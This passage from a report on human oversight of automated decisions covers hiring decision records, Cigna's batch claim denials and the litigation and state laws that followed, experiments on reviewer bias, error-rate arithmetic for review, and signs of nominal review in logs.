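| Errors found | Software read "acting manager" as "assistant"; experience should be 20 | Whether the reviewer examined the output |
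| Decision | Reject, 10:09 | The outcome, and the time spent |
| Reason | "Has never run a payroll, which the advertisement lists as essential" | Whether another recruiter would agree after reading the same file |
| Authority | Reviewer could shortlist without further approval | Whether the review could have changed the result |
| Notice | Told of AI use on 3 October; rejection and reason sent on 16 October | What the applicant knew, and when |
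| Challenge | None so far | Whether anyone looked at the case again |
| Access and deletion | Recruitment team and auditor; delete after 12 months unless there is a complaint | Who can see the record, and for how long |

The software can fill in most of the record. The recruiter has to write only the first judgement, any errors and the reason. These entries also reveal the most about the review, because a recruiter who just accepts the score has little to put in them. "Not a good fit" would fill the reason field, but nobody could check it against the application.

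The record also shows that an AI error does not always lead to a wrong decision. The software undervalued applicant 612's experience, and the recruiter noticed, but the application still failed on an essential requirement. If the same misreading appears in other records, the employer can report it to the supplier and look for applicants whose outcome depended on those five points.

Some entries need to be checked against other records. For example, a recruiter could look at the score before entering a "first judgement" that agrees with it. The event log can show this if it records when the score appeared on the screen.

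### Privacy, cost and legal exposure

A more complete record means the employer holds more personal data. According to the minutes, Kimura, a member of MIC's expert group, warned in February that unneeded information could pile up and lead to improper profiling, and asked that the Guidelines consider disposal as well as safe storage. A rejected applicant may want the employer to be able to explain its decision, but would probably not want it to keep a file on them for ten years.

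The employer can store the parts of a record separately and delete them at different times. It might delete the application after a year and keep the score, decision and reason for three years under a random number instead of a name. It could then still calculate how often recruiters disagreed with the software, but it could no longer check whether the recruiters were right or score the application again. Removing the name doesn't always make a record anonymous, because a free-text reason can also identify someone. Recruiters should not see the data on sex or ethnicity that the employer needs to test for discrimination.

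Companies have also described ways to limit who sees the data. According to MIC and METI's appendix, Ubie, a Japanese medical AI company, only uses generative models with options to let only the hospital access its data and to keep that data out of training. The users' association recommends using approved tools and masking personal details in customer data before the AI receives it. If the employer masks part of an application, its decision record should include a copy of what the model received, or the employer won't be able to reconstruct the score.

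Text takes up very little storage, but 1,000 recorded video interviews at 200 megabytes each take up 200 gigabytes. The supplier may also charge for keeping an old model available. For most employers, though, the recruiter's time costs far more. If it takes two minutes to write down the judgement and reason, 950 rejections take nearly 32 hours on top of the reading. An employer could ask for a full reason only where the recruiter disagrees with the software or the case is unusual, and use a short list of standard reasons for the rest. That saves time, but it makes agreeing with the software less work than disagreeing, which is a poor incentive if the aim is independent judgement.

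A candid record can help the other side in a legal dispute. If the recruiter writes that the applicant "would probably want parental leave", the employer has created evidence of discrimination, and in an American lawsuit the claimant can usually demand relevant records. A lawyer may therefore advise the company to write less, but this helps only if the accusation is true. An employer with a good reason for a rejection needs the record to prove it, and under the GDPR it may also need evidence that the score did not determine the result.

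Employers usually compromise by deleting records on a fixed schedule, whatever the records contain, and stopping as soon as they expect a claim. Deleting only embarrassing records, or starting to delete after a complaint arrives, would look much worse than having no records at all. Companies can also keep their lawyers' assessment of a case separate from the decision record, which should contain the facts and the recruiter's reason.

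### Oversight that loosens in stages

Full review of every case is most useful while a system is new and nobody knows how often it fails. Oversight can then loosen as evidence accumulates. Suppose a company runs a pilot in which an AI system issues acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, and a physician's part in the decisions shrinks in three stages:

| Stage | Physician's part | Effect of a mistake that the physician notices |
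|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | The patient never receives it |
| Up to the 500th patient | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already be using the medicine |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The same, and most mistakes are outside the sample |

In PDPC's terms, the physician is in the loop for the first 100 patients. Reviewing decisions after the fact is weaker oversight than having a human over the loop, unless the physician reviews them soon enough to stop the treatment. The company could also let the AI choose only from a short list of topical medicines, which would limit the harm at every stage. This resembles IMDA's advice to restrict what an agent can do before deciding which of its actions need approval.

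The two thresholds provide quite different amounts of evidence. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one case out of 200, there is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no such case, compared with about 8% for 500 patients. A clean first stage therefore wouldn't establish that serious mistakes are rare, although 100 cases are enough to reveal a bad system.

The physician also has to record how many prescriptions they changed and why, and someone has to review the results before the next stage starts. Reaching the 100th patient isn't evidence in itself, because the pilot has tested very little if the physician approved each prescription in a few seconds. The count should arguably start again when the company replaces the model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

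An employer could copy the design by having a recruiter approve the first 100 rejections, review the next 400 while the letters are held, and then read a weekly sample. But mistakes are harder to notice in hiring. A patient whose acne gets worse will probably come back, which reveals some mistakes without any review, whereas a rejected applicant usually applies elsewhere and the employer never learns that it turned down a good candidate. The sample may be almost the only source of information about wrong rejections, so the employer has less reason to let it shrink.

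## Whether human reviewers correct AI errors

A company can adopt every procedure the guidance recommends and still have reviewers who approve whatever the software proposes. In the best-documented case, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, were responsible for reviewing certain claims before the company denied them.

### Cigna's batches of denials

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software used a simple matching rule and did not learn from data. It approved payment when the codes on a claim matched Cigna's list of diagnoses accepted as grounds for particular tests and treatments. Otherwise, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a Cigna doctor to sign. The doctor therefore had much the same task as a recruiter who confirms an AI's rejections.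 Elizabeth Edwards of the National Health Law Program, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*, thinks very simple algorithms like this cause a lot of the harm in claim decisions.

Cigna denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The denial letter carried the signature of a Cigna doctor who, according to internal records, denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

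Cigna's own productivity records exposed the practice. Every month its medical directors received a spreadsheet showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. At 1.2 seconds per claim, all the doctors together spent 100 hours on 300,000 claims over two months. Reading each file for three minutes would have taken 15,000 hours. A denial letter could not have shown how quickly the claims were reviewed, because it had a doctor's name on it and looked like the result of an individual decision.

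Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. The company describes PxDx as sorting technology that matches codes for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and says it uses no algorithms or AI. Cigna also says that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that nobody is denied care because the check happens after treatment, and that a physician can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

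Most of this is compatible with the reporting. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, the software checked five million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them. But Cigna doesn't explain in its reply how a doctor can assess a claim in 1.2 seconds. Cigna says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

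Appeals could correct only some of the mistakes, because Cigna expected just 5% of people to appeal, or 15,000 of the 300,000. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial before an outside reviewer reversed it, seven months after the test. ProPublica later reported on a letter to Cigna from Representative Rodgers, who was concerned about a reversal rate of about 80% for denials of requests for approval before treatment. PxDx denials are a different kind, and their reversal rate may well be lower.

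### The lawsuit and the new state laws

Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. At that stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The plaintiffs' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The court found that Cigna's interpretation, which would have let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contradicted the plan's plain language. It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs allege, cannot even oversee the algorithm.

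Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because of Cigna's records. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx but had no evidence. A person challenging an automated decision may thus depend on the company's own files to prove that software was involved.

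Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The California court has scheduled a trial for November 2027 and has not yet decided whether Cigna broke the law. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

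Legislators have acted faster. California already allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. State of California's *California SB 1120* (2024) adds that this person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that a matching rule isn't AI. The legislative analysis in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) gives a lawsuit against another insurer, UnitedHealth, as background, so the law was not a response to Cigna alone.

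Four states passed laws on AI use in health insurance denials in 2025, according to Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more in 2026. Differences in their wording affect whether a nominal review could satisfy them. Nebraska prohibits AI output from being the "sole basis" for a denial on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer could argue that a doctor's signature provides a second basis, even if the doctor read nothing.

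The Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* has required a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement since 1 July 2026. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds does not meet either requirement. Washington requires annual reports on AI-aided denials, which might let a regulator compare the number of denials with the hours reviewers worked. RISE's summary mentions no state that sets a minimum time per case. The future of such laws is uncertain, because a presidential order of December 2025 seeks to pre-empt most state regulation of AI, as KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reports.

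### Experiments with recruiters and lenders

Cigna's doctors had no time to disagree with the software. In studies where people did have time, biased recommendations still influenced their decisions.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control how much they favoured one race. The white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men being compared were equally qualified. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, but followed the AI's preference when it was moderately biased. When it was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates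 about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

Because the applicants were equally qualified, no single choice was clearly wrong. A participant could reasonably have used the recommendation to break a tie, but the choices taken together would still have been discriminatory. A recruiter who reviews one application at a time cannot see this kind of error, however carefully they read, because it shows only when results are compared across whole groups. Many employers nevertheless rely on individual review. HRD cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review.

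The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment in the summer of 2023, recruiting 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presented it to a wider audience.

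The researchers had members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to repay. They used the results to train models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model ignored both characteristics. Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if a chosen applicant had added up more numbers or repaid more money. About a third of the professionals worked alone, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one.

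The professionals often ignored the AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

This disagreement did not stop the discrimination. Professionals who worked alone favoured women, whereas those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also turned their choices against Italian applicants. The fair AI removed the bias against men but did not reduce the bias over nationality. Users of the generic AI discriminated even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to do so, and had shown them how each characteristic affected the grade. PDPC expects much the same information, the factors and their weights, to support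 an informed human decision.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. Their study and the Washington study used different tasks and measures, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. The Washington participants compared equally qualified people, so a recommendation could easily decide their choice. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and had stated their own preferences beforehand. One study reports the share of choices that went to a favoured group, and the other reports the share that went to the applicant with the better grade.

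Both experiments simplify hiring. Adding numbers for five minutes is a poor substitute for a job, and the European professionals earned only a few euros. Real recruiters can telephone an applicant or ask a colleague, but they may also have less time and more reason to please their employer. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the European participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

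### When reviewers help

Other research is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the software showed some wrong scores. The staff didn't know this, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding certain recommendations required a supervisor's approval. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory task would provide because the staff were doing their ordinary work.

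The staff could use information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, never opened the patient's file, and the professionals in the European experiment saw the same characteristics as the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining the two tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so human involvement lowered accuracy compared with the AI alone.

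These averages suggest that human review will be least useful for the systems that companies trust most. Many of the experiments used older AI than companies have now. When a system is more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more opportunities to change a correct output to a wrong one.

### The arithmetic of review

Three numbers determine whether review reduces errors. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct, and f the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. The errors that remain after review are:

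e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The errors that remain after human review include those that reviewers miss and those that they add. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI gets 5% of decisions wrong, and reviewers correct 40% of its errors but overturn 2% of its correct decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, the AI gets 500 wrong. Reviewers correct 200 of these and miss 300. They also overturn 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions therefore leaves 490 errors, or 4.9%, which is ten fewer than the AI made alone.

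Review reduces the total only if c divided by f is greater than (1 − e) divided by e. When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. At an error rate of 1%, the figure is 99 times. The following changes would improve the result, again with illustrative numbers:

| Arrangement | Errors before review | Errors after review |
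|---|---|---|
| Starting point: c = 40%, f = 2% | 5% | 4.9% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers wrongly overturn only 0.5% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Both improvements together | 5% | 1.5% |
| A second person checks every proposed override | 5% | 3.8% |
| Reviewers read only the riskiest fifth of cases | 5% | 3.7% |
| A better AI with the same reviewers | 2.5% | 3.5% |

For the second check in the table, the second person is assumed to judge 80% of the 390 proposed overrides correctly. Checking only the overrides takes far less work than having two people read every case. For the riskiest fifth, the company is assumed to be able to identify 2,000 cases that contain 400 of the 500 errors. Reviewers then do a fifth of the work and leave fewer mistakes than if they had read every case, because they have fewer correct outputs to overturn. They could also spend five times as long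 on each case, which might raise c.

In the last row, the AI's error rate is halved and fewer errors remain overall than at the starting point. But the same reviewers now add more errors than they correct, so review no longer works as a safeguard. The company would do better to review fewer cases or train its reviewers.

The formula counts all errors equally, which can be misleading. Suppose Cigna's doctors had reviewed denials with the illustrative rates. Wrongful denials would fall from 5% to 3% of cases, but the company would pay claims it could have refused in another 1.9%. The total error rate would hardly change, but patients are better off when an insurer pays some claims unnecessarily than when it wrongly denies them. An employer might similarly prefer to interview some weak candidates rather than reject strong ones. A company has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters before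 it judges the review.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. Green also argued that requiring oversight gives officials and the public a false sense of security, so agencies can adopt flawed systems without addressing the flaws. When a system causes harm, its operators are likely to take the blame, although the vendor and the managers who chose the system had more control over it.

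Cigna's denial letters fit the first part of this argument well, because a doctor's signature made a mismatch of codes look like a medical judgement. The evidence on blame is mixed, since news reports named individual doctors but the policyholders sued the company.

Green wants agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to approve the system. Businesses have no equivalent of this public approval, but a company could test its reviewers before adopting a system, as NIST suggests for high-stakes settings.

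People do sometimes catch errors, as in Pennsylvania, but Green's argument depends only on policies assuming that reviewers will catch them. Most of the official texts assume this when they recommend human judgement without asking for proof that it reduces errors.

Defenders of oversight can also argue that abolishing the requirement might leave the flawed system in place without a reviewer. If an AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the illustrative reviewers would reduce the error rate to 13.6%. Green would presumably answer that nobody should use such a system for important decisions. That is right in principle, but it does little for someone whose insurer or employer already uses one.

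The Cigna litigation suggests that a requirement for human review can help expose a sham review as well as disguise one, provided that somebody keeps the records and a court can order the company to disclose them. The health plans promised a decision by a medical director, so the plaintiffs could argue that Cigna had broken its promise. They could not have argued this if the plans had openly allowed automatic denials.

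A reviewer can also listen to the applicant, a benefit that the error formula leaves out. Applicant 612 might explain that "acting manager" meant running a department for two years. Even if the decision stays the same, the applicant has been heard. This benefit depends on a reviewer who opens the file and has the authority to change the result, so it does not justify nominal review.

Green's position on the burden of proof seems the most convincing part of the argument. A company that cites human review as a safeguard should be able to give at least rough values for c and f, because without them no one knows whether the review does more good than harm.

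### How well the proposed remedies work

The official texts recommend training more often than any other remedy, but the evidence for it is modest. The warning in the European experiment did not protect people from the generic AI's influence, though a warning is much less than a course. In the Washington study, Wilson and colleagues found that testing participants for unconscious associations between race and status before they screened applicants could raise the likelihood of choosing candidates who did not fit the stereotype by 13%. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers' own account for Brookings, still calls for other solutions, including regulation. Training with feedback on past cases is more promising than a general lecture on bias, because reviewers learn where their particular system fails. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed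 asked for this kind of training.

Japan's footnote on automation bias recommends that reviewers have independent reasons before they approve an AI's output, which has better experimental support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did, but did not eliminate it. People also tended to like the most effective designs least. An employer that introduces such a step should expect recruiters to complain and should resist making it optional.

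The guidance doesn't mention that a recruiter who decides before seeing the AI's recommendation may defend that decision even when the AI is correct, which would raise f. The employer could order a second reading whenever the two disagree, instead of automatically accepting either judgment.

Rechecking a sample of finished cases is the best way to estimate e, c and f, though it doesn't help most of the people affected. The sample has to be large and include cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI, since those contain the missed errors. If the AI's error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 cases will contain about five errors, far too few to tell whether reviewers catch 40% or 80% of them. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 50.

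Planting test cases with known answers among the cases under review measures c directly and requires fewer readings than a random sample. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the true rate probably lies between about 27% and 55%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that reviewers miss a large share of errors. The company should also plant correct outputs that look suspicious, or it will reward reviewers who overturn everything.

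Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered images for objects missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading applications is a different task, but if the same effect holds, c would fall as the AI improves and its errors become rarer. The test would also overstate how well reviewers normally do, because they will probably catch more errors when planted ones are frequent than when they see only the rare real ones.

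None of these remedies gives a reviewer more time or information. A doctor with 60,000 denials to sign in a month would gain little from a training course. The company first has to reduce the number of cases or hire more reviewers, and give reviewers access to the file.

### Signs of nominal review in the records

A company can look for nominal review in its event logs and decision records. Several of the useful fields already appear in the sample record for applicant 612, and each can mislead:

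| Field | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Too short to read the file | A reviewer may leave a file open during lunch, and some cases really are simple |
| Documents opened | The reviewer never opened the application | Opening a document isn't reading it |
| Order of steps | The score appeared before the reviewer entered a first judgement | The reviewer may have seen the score elsewhere, such as in a ranked list |
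| Override rate | Close to zero over many cases | The AI may be very accurate, or reviewers may overturn cases at random to look diligent |
| Written reason | The same sentence in hundreds of records | Many cases can share a valid reason, while varied wording may come from a language model |
| Planted cases | Reviewers miss most of the known errors | Reviewers may recognise the planted cases and examine only those carefully |
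| Reversals on appeal | Appeals often succeed | Few people appeal, and their cases may be unusually strong |

An average review time can hide large differences between cases. If a doctor signed 95% of denials in batches at 0.2 seconds each and examined the other 5% for 20 seconds each, the average would still be about 1.2 seconds. A company should therefore look at the full distribution of review times and record whether a person approved cases one at a time or in batches. It could also time a few careful reviewers to find out how long a careful reading takes. If it turns that figure into a target, reviewers will learn to keep files open for that long, whether or not they read them.

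Override rates are even less informative, because random overrides can produce the same rate as careful ones. The illustrative reviewers overturn 3.9% of all outputs and leave 4.9% wrong, whereas random overrides at the same rate would leave 8.5% wrong. The European professionals rejected the AI's preferred applicant so often that they would have looked very independent by this measure, yet the AI's bias still affected their choices.

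Such fields are better evidence that a review didn't take place than that it did. A reviewer can't read anything properly in 1.2 seconds, but a recorded time of five minutes doesn't prove that the reviewer read properly.
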